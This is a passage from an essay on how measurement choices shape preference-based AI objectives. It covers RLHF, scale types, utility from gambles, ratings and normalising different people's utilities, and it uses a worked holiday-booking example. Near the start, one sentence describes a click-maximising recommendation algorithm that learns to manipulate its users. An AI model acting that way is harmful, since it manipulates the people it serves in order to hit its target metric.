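# How the choice of measure shapes AI objectives meant to respect people's wishes

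## Turning "respect people's wishes" into something a machine can score

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Much of the field works with some form of preference-respecting objective, a goal defined by how well outcomes or actions match what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell states the idea in its purest form in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The machine starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them from human behaviour. The proposal addresses the problem that designers who write an objective by hand nearly always leave something out. For instance, a social media algorithm whose target is clicks will learn to manipulate its users until their clicking becomes easier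 to predict.

For a person, "respect other people's wishes" works well enough without a precise definition. Suppose a friend offers to book one holiday for a couple, Ana and Ben, who disagree about where to go. The friend asks them both, notices that Ana has gone quiet, suggests a compromise and drops it if they dislike it. The friend never writes down how much Ana wants the coast. A household software assistant given the same job must compare the candidate plans and book the best one, so it needs a definition of "best" that it can compute.

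A ranking of the plans would be enough for the software to choose between them if every booking were certain. But bookings fall through, and to choose between a certain week in the city and a seven-in-ten chance of a week on the coast, the software needs a number for how much better the coast is. Training also requires a quantity that rises or falls with each small step a learning algorithm takes to improve a system. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function and learns to maximise its expected total reward. Control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise losses, and economists maximise utility, a number for how much somebody wants an outcome. Russell groups all of these under the "standard model".

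The reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues derived the conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true. One of them is completeness, which requires that a person prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this condition, but someone who has no view on how justice compares with mercy does not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals free of incomparability and incommensurability, meaning goals whose parts all trade off on one scale. If Ana cannot say how a week by the sea compares with a week near her sister, software that stores one number per plan will still rank one above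 the other or treat them as equal.

### Construct, operationalisation, measure

Social scientists have long measured things that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, the procedure that assigns numbers to it an operationalisation, and the resulting number a measure.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms people attribute to unfair software come from a mismatch between what the software is meant to measure (the construct) and how it measures it (the operationalisation). One of its cases, reported by Human Rights Watch, is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a rolling one-month window. A claimant whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another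 £1,000 on 29 April could lose benefit because the system added the payments correctly but treated the £2,000 total as a monthly wage.

In the holiday case, the construct is how far a booking respects Ana's and Ben's wishes. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe four levels between a construct and a number. The first is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by "respecting a wish". The second is the systematised concept, a narrower, explicit definition linked to something observable. One possible definition is that a plan respects Ana's wishes to the extent that Ana, after some thought, would choose it over the others. The third level is the instruments, which here are ways of eliciting preferences, such as a forced choice between two plans, a rating from one to ten, or a search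 through past bookings. The fourth is the measurements these instruments produce.

Keeping these levels apart lets people object to a definition without knowing statistics. Ben, for example, might reject "after some thought" even if it suits Ana. An unwritten definition exists only in the scoring rules and the code, where, as Wallach and colleagues point out, hardly anyone but a machine learning researcher can examine it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) at least keeps the two ends apart in its notation. One symbol stands for a person's true experienced well-being, which nobody can observe directly, and the same symbol with a hat stands for the system's estimate.

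The best-known operationalisation of people's wishes in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then ask people to compare the model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences with a single score. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. There are decisions even in how the comparisons get onto paper. Some early projects let people mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-step scale, and then reduced the mark to a yes-or-no signal before training the reward model. Strength of feeling went in at one end and did not come out at the other. (How the score weighs one person against another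 is a further matter.)

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind using RLHF to measure preferences: each person has a preference about the answers, the task captures that preference, and combining people's responses recovers the true signal where they disagree. Because these assumptions are about people, all three can be false even when the developer's code is correct.

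RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a leading model. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe current recipes that rely on rewards a computer can verify and that train several specialist models before merging them into one. A computer can check a sum without data about what people want. But many things people want from an assistant can't be checked this way, and Lambert sees preference data as the tool for these, including style and tastes that are hard to quantify.

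### Forced, conventional and value-laden choices

Some choices in building a measure matter much more than others. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) offers a useful test for identifying them, which counts a choice as value-laden if the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. Ohnesorge doubts that the values of the people affected can settle these choices.

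The test needs both halves. It matters a great deal whether climate scientists measure global temperature with instruments or by asking people how warm they feel, but the evidence settles the question, so that choice is forced. They can then report the result in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but nobody is better or worse off either way, so that choice is conventional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, such choices depend on consensus among humans rather than on facts about nature.

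Ohnesorge uses carbon accounting as an example of a choice between measures that is unsettled and has real consequences. A statistician can assign the emissions from a product's life cycle to the country that made it or to the country that consumed it. Both figures can be accurate, but the choice affects which government is held responsible, and no physical measurement can settle which figure to use.

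To a developer, a value-laden choice can look like a conventional one. The formula needs a measure, several candidates seem technically sound, and the one from the last well-known paper is readily available. Mouser (2025), in *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes this happening with fairness metrics. Each metric counts some things and ignores others, so each carries its own philosophy of fairness, but researchers mostly adopt whichever has caught on. By the time an ethicist or a regulator arrives, the choice of metric has already set the terms of the discussion. The essay gives no figures for how often this happens, though the mechanism is plausible. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that disputes that appear to be about fairness formulas are largely disagreements over what fairness is. They want people to argue about those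 values openly, since the people a system affects will find it hard to join a debate conducted in mathematics.

A harmless measurement convention can become a value-laden choice when the measure is put to a new use. Measuring height, for example, requires deciding whether to count hair or shoes, and for most purposes either answer is fine. But if a furniture maker designs every desk around standing height, a wheelchair user, for whom sitting height matters, gets a desk that doesn't fit. Whether a choice is value-laden therefore depends on what happens as a result of the number. A preference-respecting objective always has consequences, because the system acts on it.

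The steps in turning wishes into a score include attaching numbers to one person's wishes, putting two people's numbers on a common scale, learning a reward from many people at once, and deciding which wishes count. At each step, we can ask whether the evidence forces the choice, whether the choice is a harmless convention, or whether somebody is making a moral judgement. The answer may differ between steps.

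### What alignment research takes for granted

Alignment papers seldom say what they mean by "values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that 90% treat values as measurable. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. The review also found that 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by "values", so at least 69% must treat values as measurable without defining them. This amounts to going from the background concept to the instrument without specifying what the instrument should measure.

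How they chose the papers affects how these numbers should be interpreted. They began with four heavily cited papers from the literature that established RLHF for language models. They then drew an initial pool of 576 papers from a search of work published between 2016 and 2024 that cites those four, and sorted the pool by citation count. Discarding papers that mention value alignment only in passing left 94. Two annotators read each paper against a rubric of thirteen questions, each with two substantive answers and a "not applicable" option for unclear cases.

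A sample built from RLHF's four founding papers will lean towards preferences, since it excludes any article on machine ethics that cites none of them. The 82% figure therefore describes prominent work that builds on RLHF better than it describes alignment research as a whole, and Smart and colleagues do not claim that their sample is complete. The sampling period also ends before the last two years' changes in training.

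The coding also required judgment, since annotators often had to infer a position that a paper never states. The rubric defines "measurable" strongly, to mean that researchers can record values as data with negligible loss of precision. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer on measurability 88.8% of the time, and on preferences versus principles 85.5% of the time. But when nearly every paper gets the same answer, two annotators will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for this and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.27 and 0.37 on those two questions. The exact percentages could therefore be off by a lot, but a gap of 82 to 9 is wide enough that it would remain even so.

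Why do so many researchers make the substitution? "Human values" is a vague phrase, and preferences come with a century of ready-made mathematics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the resulting outlook preferentist and break it into four theses:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
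2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with several people if it acts to satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that most approaches to alignment assume two or more of these four views, and they challenge all four. They propose instead that an AI system should meet standards that fit its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

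The measurement requirements increase most between the third thesis and the fourth. The first three need only a number for how much each person likes each outcome. The fourth also needs a way to combine different people's numbers, which the first three don't provide. Russell, who wants machines to serve human preferences, considers it an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

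### Ana, Ben and three holidays

Back to the household assistant. It has to book one holiday for Ana and Ben together, and there are three plans to choose from. Suppose the eliciting has gone as well as it possibly could. Both of them thought hard and answered honestly, and the assistant now holds these utilities:

| Plan | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0 |
| City | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Mountains | 0 | 1 |

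Each person's favourite plan scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. Ana wants the coast and thinks the city is only a little better than the mountains. Ben wants the mountains but would like the city nearly as much. The table gives the assistant every score it asked for, but which plan wins still depends on the measure. Two developers who both sincerely mean to respect Ana's and Ben's wishes could therefore build assistants that book different holidays.

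## Scale types and what a utility number can mean

The table gives the city 0.2 for Ana. Before we add that number to Ben's 0.9, we need to know what fact about Ana it records. Nobody has measured the strength of Ana's wish for the city the way we can measure the weight of a suitcase.

Representational measurement theory deals with this problem. Psychologists, economists and mathematicians built most of it after 1950, partly in answer to physicists who thought psychology could not measure anything. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes set out its two basic questions: when numbers can stand for a set of observations and, when they can, how much freedom remains in choosing them.

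### From preferences to numbers

The theory starts with a set of things and a relation between them, before any numbers are assigned. For weight, the things are objects and the relation is "x is at least as heavy as y", which can be observed by putting two objects on a pan balance. For preference, the things are the three holidays and the relation is "Ana likes x at least as much as y", which the assistant can observe by letting her choose between two holidays at a time.

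The next step is to define a mapping, a rule that gives each holiday a number. A mapping u represents Ana's preferences if u(x) is at least as large as u(y) exactly when Ana likes x at least as much as y. She ranks the coast first, then the city, then the mountains, so a mapping that gives them 3, 2 and 1 represents her preferences.

No such mapping exists for some patterns of choice. Suppose Ana picks the coast over the city, the city over the mountains, and the mountains over the coast. The coast's number would have to be larger than the city's, the city's larger than the mountains', and the mountains' larger than the coast's, which is impossible.

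A representation theorem gives the conditions under which a mapping exists. For a ranking of finitely many options, Ana's preferences must meet two. They must be transitive: if she likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, she likes x at least as much as z. They must also be connected, which is another name for the completeness that the reward hypothesis requires. The proof scores each holiday by counting the holidays, itself included, that Ana likes no more than it. The coast scores 3, the city 2 and the mountains 1, and holidays she likes equally get equal scores.

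A uniqueness theorem then identifies all the other mappings that would work equally well. If the assistant knows only Ana's ranking, it could use any numbers in the right order, such as 3, 2 and 1; 100, 2 and 1; or 1, 0.999 and 0. The gap between the coast and the city is then 1, 98 or 0.001, and Ana's choices give no reason to prefer any of these figures.

We have much less freedom in choosing numbers for weight, because a balance allows a further observation. We can put two objects in the same pan and see what balances them, and the weight of the pair must equal the sum of the two weights. Once we have picked an object to count as one kilogram, every other number follows. The physicist Norman Campbell thought that all real measurement needed an operation of this kind. Psychology had nothing like it, so he concluded that psychologists could not measure.

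### Scale types and meaningful statements

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were really arguing about the word "measurement". Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that it comes in several forms, which we can tell apart by asking which changes to the numbers leave the scale serving all its purposes. Measurement theorists call these changes admissible transformations. Three of Stevens's scale types matter for utility. (The fourth, the nominal scale, uses numbers purely as labels, as on football shirts.)

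| Scale type | Admissible transformations | What they preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Hardness of minerals, by which scratches which |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | Order and ratios of differences | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Order, ratios of differences, and ratios | Mass, length |

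Stevens also gave a quick test for scale type. If a scale still serves its purpose after we add a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still serves its purpose after we square or cube the values, it is not even an interval scale.

A scale's type depends on how something is measured as well as on what is measured. The scratch test only ranks minerals by hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, allow a ratio scale. Measures of AI systems also differ in scale type. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classes training time as a ratio scale and a model's place on a leaderboard as ordinal, since we learn that one model beats another but not by how much.

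A statement about measurements is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no transformation admissible for the scale type can change whether it is true. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, illustrate this with temperature. A reading of 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice a reading of 40, but in Celsius the same two temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, and the warmer one is six times the colder. The ratio changes because the two scales place zero at different temperatures, so "twice as hot" is meaningless on these scales.

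Ratios of temperature differences are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. The rise from 40 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice the rise from 40 to 60, and it is still twice as large after conversion to Celsius. Roberts and colleagues get this wrong when they suggest that one climate policy might achieve a 10% larger temperature decrease than another in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius. That cannot happen, because the scales' different zero points cancel in the subtraction, and conversion multiplies both decreases by five ninths. The same distinction between values and differences determines what we can say about utilities.

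The test also applies to averages. If group A has a higher average temperature than group B in Celsius, it has one in Fahrenheit too, because the conversion rescales and shifts both averages in the same way. With ordinal scores, the comparison can reverse. Luce and Suppes give an example in which one group scores 1, 4 and 5, another scores 2, 3 and 6, and the second group has the higher mean (3.67 against 3.33). If the scores are relabelled without changing their order, so that 3 becomes 2.1, 4 becomes 5, 5 becomes 6 and 6 becomes 6.1, the first group has 1, 5 and 6, the second has 2, 2.1 and 6.1, and the first group's mean is higher (4 against 3.4). The first group's median is higher both before and after, because relabelling in order never changes who is in the middle.

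Psychologists routinely computed means from ordinal scales. Stevens called this "illegal" but saw little point in outlawing it, since it often led to fruitful results. The size of the error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are.

### What gambles add

Ana ranks the coast first, the city second and the mountains last. That ranking isn't enough to decide between a certain week in the city and a gamble with a 70% chance of the coast and a 30% chance of the mountains. If the assistant scores the coast 1, the city 0.2 and the mountains 0, the gamble has an expected score of 0.7 and beats the city. If it scores the city 0.9 instead, the ranking is the same but the city beats the gamble.

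In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern added gambles to the outcomes that a person compares. Their axioms are conditions on the person's preferences. Ana must rank all gambles completely and transitively. Her preferences must be continuous, so that if she ranks three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if she prefers x to y, she also prefers a gamble that offers x to an otherwise identical gamble that offers y.

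If Ana meets these conditions, there is a utility function U that represents her preferences, and for any gamble that gives x with probability p and y otherwise,

U(gamble) = p × U(x) + (1 − p) × U(y).

The assistant can now find the city's utility for Ana. It sets the coast at 1 and the mountains at 0, and offers her a choice between the city for certain and a gamble on the coast, with the mountains if she loses. She gambles at even odds but takes the city when the chance of the coast is only one in ten. She is indifferent when that chance is 0.2, so the city must have the same utility as the gamble at that point, which is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The same procedure gives 0.9 for Ben, whose best plan is the mountains and whose worst is the coast. He will give up a certain week in the city only if the mountains are at least 90% likely.

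The assistant's choice of 1 for the coast and 0 for the mountains was arbitrary. If it had started with 100 and 20 instead, Ana's same answer would have put the city at 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. Each new number is 80 times the old one plus 20. The uniqueness theorem for von Neumann-Morgenstern utility allows this kind of change and no other, so the scale is an interval scale. "The coast is five times as good as the city" is therefore as meaningless as "twice as hot", because 1 is five times 0.2 but 100 is less than three times 36. "The step from the mountains to the coast is five times the step from the mountains to the city" is true with either set of numbers.

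For one person, the zero and unit are set by convention, but where the city falls between the other two plans must be established from evidence. The choice of zero and unit starts to matter when a second person's utilities, which have their own zero and unit, are combined with the first's, so anyone who combines utilities needs a normalisation rule.

All of this depends on the axioms. According to Luce and Suppes, the axioms seemed reasonable as rules for a rational person but not necessarily as a description of real people, and psychologists went on to devise experiments that cast doubt on them. If Ana violates independence, the number for the city may depend on which gamble the assistant asked about, and software that stores only a single 0.2 will hide that dependence.

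### Wanting the coast badly and being willing to gamble for it

The axioms are only about which gambles Ana would choose, so they don't support reading "five times the step" as "Ana wants the coast five times as much as she wants the city". She might have a 0.2 for the city because she thinks little of it, or because she likes it well enough but enjoys a long shot.

To separate them, the assistant would need to observe a different relation. It could ask her whether swapping the mountains for the city would be a bigger improvement than swapping the city for the coast. Luce and Suppes use the term "difference measurement" for building a scale from such comparisons of gaps. If her answers are consistent enough, this also gives an interval scale, whose numbers reflect how large she judges each gap to be.

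Suppose Ana and Ben both say that the step from their worst plan to the city is as large as the step from the city to their best plan. The city then scores 0.5 for each of them on the gap scale. Their answers about gambles can still put it at 0.2 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben, if Ana likes taking chances and Ben hates the thought of ending up with his least favourite holiday. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require the two scales to rank the plans in the same order, but not to space them the same way.

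The difference matters when people's numbers are added together. With the numbers from gambles, the city totals 1.1, while the coast and the mountains total 1.0 each. With the numbers from gaps, all three plans tie at 1.0. In that case, the city's lead in the table comes entirely from Ana's and Ben's attitudes to risk.

Luce and Suppes describe a related split that involves no introspection. One utility scale is built from a person's choices between gambles. The other is built from their preferences over receiving two things together, so that the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its parts. Under plausible assumptions, the relationship between the two scales is nonlinear except in a special case, so means computed on one need not agree with means computed on the other. Luce and Suppes think the choice of scale depends on the question.

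One could reply that someone who accepts a four-in-five chance of the mountains for a shot at the coast does want the coast more, and that asking people how much more they want one option than another invites answers that no choice can confirm. This objection has some force when the assistant is deciding for Ana alone, because her attitude to risk is then part of what it should respect, and the number from gambles is the right one for predicting what she would choose. The objection has much less force when the assistant is weighing her against Ben, since it is unclear why Ben's plan should gain because he is cautious. Evidence about their preferences cannot settle which scale should count when weighing them against each other, and the answer can change the booking, so the choice of scale is value-laden in Ohnesorge's sense.

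### What happens when Ben's numbers are only a ranking

Suppose now that the assistant never asked about gambles. Ben ranked the mountains first, the city second and the coast last, and a programmer filled in 1, 0.9 and 0 because they looked about right. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking just as well, including the cubes of these:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Total | Ben, cubed | New total |
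|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| City | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.729 | 0.929 |
| Mountains | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The city goes from first place to last, though Ben's preferences haven't changed. Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon (2026), in *Characterizations of continuous adequate objective functions for ordinal or interval scaled data*, call an objective function adequate for a given set of transformations if none of them changes which solution is best. For rankings, the sum of Ana's and Ben's scores is not adequate, because the winner depends on which numbers the programmer chose to represent each ranking.

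If the 0.9 came from gambles, the evidence rules out cubing it. A utility of 0.729 would mean Ben is indifferent between the city and a 72.9% chance of the mountains, but he has said he would need a 90% chance. The number would be 0.9 whether or not it came from gambles, so a developer who receives the table without a record of how its numbers were obtained cannot tell whether the total means anything.

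### Averages of ratings

In practice, an assistant would probably ask Ana and Ben to rate each plan from one to ten. Happiness surveys use the same kind of scale, and economists have argued for years about whether its steps are equal or its numbers only show order.

Bond and Lang (2019) took the strict view in *The sad truth about happiness scales*. Surveys typically ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers then compare the average happiness of two groups. Bond and Lang showed that real data will hardly ever meet the conditions under which such answers establish which average is higher, however far apart the answers are in true happiness. One condition is that nobody in the happier group chooses the bottom answer and nobody in the less happy group chooses the top one.

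Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. But a bell curve can become skewed when the scale is relabelled. Suppose group A has mean 1 and variance 1, and group B has mean 0.8 and variance 2, so A is happier on average but B is more spread out. Replacing each happiness level h by exp(c × h), with c positive, keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A group with mean m and variance v then has a new average of exp(c × m + c² × v / 2). With c = 1, this is about 4.5 for A and 6.0 for B, so B is now happier on average. Any c above 0.4 reverses the result. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead lowers the more spread-out group's average relative to the other's, so unless the two variances are equal, some relabelling of this family will reverse the comparison.

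Bond and Lang's (2018) empirical companion, a working paper with the same title, applies this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and shows that relabelling can reverse all nine. The best known is the Easterlin paradox, that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet countries do not always become happier as they grow richer. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, average happiness on the bell-curve assumption fell slightly as national income rose, and the spread of happiness also fell. A relabelling that stretches the bottom of the scale gives more weight to the shrinking number of very unhappy people. At c = −0.68 the decline in average happiness disappears, and at more negative values of c happiness rises with income. This rise is not statistically significant at the 5% level until c = −2.25, so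 a moderate relabelling removes the paradox without establishing that happiness rises with national income.

Critics replied that a relabelling may be possible but implausible. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argued that reversals require people to use the answer scale in a strongly non-linear way, but the evidence suggests that people treat its steps as roughly equal. In German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

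The largest test so far is Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025). They ran an experiment on how people use answer scales and found that the steps are only mildly unequal. They built an index of non-linearity that runs from 0 for equal steps to 1 for the most extreme relabelling, and counted a relabelling as plausible if it was no higher on the index than the upper end of their experimental estimates. They then reproduced 72 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals, with 3,163 main results. About 20% of these results change sign under at least one plausible relabelling, and about 60% do if any relabelling is allowed.

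That leaves some 40% that no relabelling of the answers can reverse, which seems to conflict with Bond and Lang. But Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that differences in happiness among people who all tick "7" are either too small to overturn what the answers show or point in a direction that wouldn't overturn it. Bond and Lang don't assume this, and Kaiser and Lepinteur agree that without the assumption almost any sign can be wrong.

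Some results hold however the scale is relabelled, provided the relabelling keeps the answers in order. If unemployment, for example, lowers the share of people above every possible point on the scale, no such relabelling can make it appear beneficial. But if something moves people up in one part of the scale and down in another, a relabelling can reverse the result by magnifying one of those parts.

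The finding about sizes is more worrying than the one about signs for anyone who wants to trade people's ratings off against each other. Governments use wellbeing surveys to work out how much extra income would make up for losing a job, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this exchange rate can change tenfold under plausible relabellings. A system that adds up ratings relies on such exchange rates. It needs to establish whether two points lost by Ana outweigh three gained by Ben, not just that Ana lost and Ben gained. Medians would avoid the problem, as Kaiser and Lepinteur acknowledge, but policy questions are usually about means, and a median isn't much help with only two people and three holidays.

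Treating ratings as an interval scale is a reasonable approximation for some purposes, much as Stevens thought. But even if the steps are roughly evenly spaced, different people may use them differently. Bond and Lang tested the assumption that different groups report their happiness in the same way, and rejected it wherever the data allowed a test. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* is more optimistic. It suggests that people who want others to understand them may settle on the same obvious way of using a scale without discussing it, though it describes the evidence for this as rather thin.

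### Limits of the test

A meaningful statement can be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example of someone who claims to weigh 1,000 times what they weighed a year ago. The claim is false in both kilograms and pounds, so it is meaningful. It might also be useful as a sign that someone misread the scales. Similarly, a statement about Ana's utilities can have the same truth value under every change of zero and unit and still be wrong because she was tired when she answered. Roberts and colleagues treat usefulness and legitimacy as separate requirements from meaningfulness, and usefulness depends on what someone needs the number for.

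The simple definition of meaningfulness also fails for some ordinary preferences. People often can't tell similar options apart. Ana may be indifferent between a hotel 100 metres from the beach and one at 150 metres, and between 150 and 200, yet clearly prefer 100 to 200. Her indifference is not transitive, so no ordinary ranking fits. Measurement theorists handle this with a semiorder, in which she prefers x to y only if x's score exceeds y's by more than some threshold. Suppose she can't tell two hotels apart but prefers a third to both. With a threshold of 1, the scores 0, 0 and 2 fit her choices, and so do 0, 0.5 and 2. No transformation turns the first set into the second, because it would have to turn 0 into both 0 and 0.5. Checking a statement against every admissible transformation would therefore miss some equally good sets of scores, so we have to check it on all the acceptable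 scales directly.

Baccelli (2018), in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, notes that the theory is no longer the central paradigm in the philosophy of measurement, partly because critics find that it describes real measuring procedures poorly. Baccelli replies that describing procedures was generally never its purpose. That seems right, but it leaves most of the work to the developer of a household assistant. The theorems establish what 0.2 means if Ana's answers obey the axioms, but not how to get such answers from her.

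The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic objection. An attribute may or may not be a quantity, with amounts that stand in ratios to each other. This is a question of fact, and Michell thinks psychologists have mostly assumed the answer. Stevens asked people to judge how many times louder one tone was than another, and called the result a ratio scale of loudness. Luce and Suppes report that Michell regards this as little more than a play on the word "ratio". By the same reasoning, if Ana is asked for a number from one to ten, she will give one whether or not her wishes come in amounts.

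Measurement theorists accept that a scale needs empirical support, and they have found ways to test for it that don't require combining two wishes as one would combine two weights on a balance. One is conjoint measurement, which examines how two features of an option combine. Suppose Ana is indifferent between ten nights in a plain hotel and seven in a good one, and also between seven nights in a grand hotel and fourteen in a plain one. If length and comfort each add their own amount to her liking for a trip, she must also be indifferent between ten nights in the grand hotel and fourteen in the good one. If she isn't, no pair of scales for length and comfort will add up to her preferences. Her answers could pass or fail this test, and Michell requires that kind of test for any claim to have measured something.

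This objection applies less to a number derived from gambles than to a rating. Luce and Suppes point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method takes its numbers from the probabilities in the gambles. Ana's 0.2 is the chance of the coast at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the city, and such a chance can exist even if her desire for a holiday is not a quantity. But then 0.2 describes her choices under risk, and adding it to Ben's 0.9 does not give an amount of anything they have.

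## Putting different people's wishes on one scale

In the holiday table, the city wins with a total of 1.1, against 1.0 each for the coast and the mountains. That result depends on giving both Ana and Ben a score of 1 for their favourite plans. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities do not fix the zero or unit of each person's scale, so the assistant could just as correctly have scored the coast 10 for Ana, the city 2 and the mountains 0. The coast would then win with 10, ahead of the city on 2.9 and the mountains on 1. If the assistant had multiplied Ben's scores by ten instead, the mountains would win with 10, ahead of the city on 9.2.

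Where each person's scale has its zero doesn't affect the ranking of the plans. Adding 5 to all of Ana's numbers, for example, raises every plan's total by 5. Only the relative size of the units matters. Suppose one unit on Ana's scale counts as much as w units on Ben's. The coast then totals w, the mountains total 1, and the city totals 0.2w + 0.9. The mountains win if w is below 0.5, the coast wins if it is above 1.125, and the city wins in between. The assistant can't determine w from what Ana and Ben told it about gambles.

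### What information a rule may use

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a general way to study this problem, which Kevin Roberts describes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006). We first decide which sets of utility numbers carry the same information, and then require a rule for combining the numbers to rank the options the same way for all of those sets. This extends the idea of an admissible transformation from one person to a whole group. For a group, it matters whether different people's numbers may change separately or only together.

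| What the numbers convey | Changes that lose no information | A rule that can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | A separate order-preserving change for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Each person's gaps between options | Multiply by a positive number and add any number, both chosen separately for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Gaps that we can compare between people | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive number, then add a separate number for each person | The sum of utilities |
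| Levels that we can compare between people | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Maximin, which ranks options by how the worst-off person fares |
| Both levels and gaps | Multiply by the same positive number and add the same number for everyone | The sum or maximin |

Ana's and Ben's utilities belong in the second row, but adding them requires at least the third. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976) use conditions of this kind to define what a planner knows about people's utilities. Roberts reports that they proved the following result. If a planner can compare differences in utility between people but not levels, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities, except possibly where totals tie. If the planner must also treat everyone symmetrically, the weights are equal. So if the assistant could compare Ana's gains with Ben's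 and nothing else, it would have almost no alternative to adding them up, but the hard part is justifying that comparison.

Even the last row omits some information. Suppose a rule treats utilities of 10 and 10 for two people as equally good as 8 and 14. Multiplying every utility by 2 and subtracting 10 loses no information, so the rule must also treat 10 and 10 as equally good as 6 and 18. The rule's aversion to inequality therefore cannot increase as inequality grows, because the numbers don't measure how large the inequality is.

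### Arrow's theorem

The first row of the table is the subject of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into one social ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. If everybody prefers one option to another, the social ranking must place the preferred option higher. No single person may dictate the result. And the social ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

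Majority voting fails because the majority's preferences can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three friends each rank the coast, the city and the mountains from best to worst. The first friend's order is coast, city, mountains; the second's is city, mountains, coast; and the third's is mountains, coast, city. Two of the three prefer the coast to the city, two prefer the city to the mountains, and two prefer the mountains to the coast.

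Utilities from gambles contain more than a ranking, but Sen proved that they don't help as long as each person's zero and unit can be set arbitrarily. Independence requires the choice between the city and the mountains to depend only on people's utilities for those two. Ana's are 0.2 and 0, but they could equally be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 7. Any two numbers will do if the city's is larger, so the only information left is that she prefers the city. The size of the gap between them is meaningful only when compared with another gap on the same scale. That comparison needs a third plan, and independence rules out using one.

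A normalisation rule, which puts different people's utilities on a common scale, starts from the second row of Sen's table and so must break one of Arrow's conditions. The usual rules break independence, because how much the step from the mountains to the city counts for Ana depends on what she thinks of the coast. Whether this makes interpersonal comparisons strictly necessary is disputed. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2023) agrees with most theorists that social choice can do without them in a narrow sense, but argues that the claim that they are necessary in a broader sense fits the current state of the field.

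### Five ways to set the unit

All the rules below have the same form. For a person with utility u(x) for plan x, they compute

v(x) = (u(x) − min u) / s,

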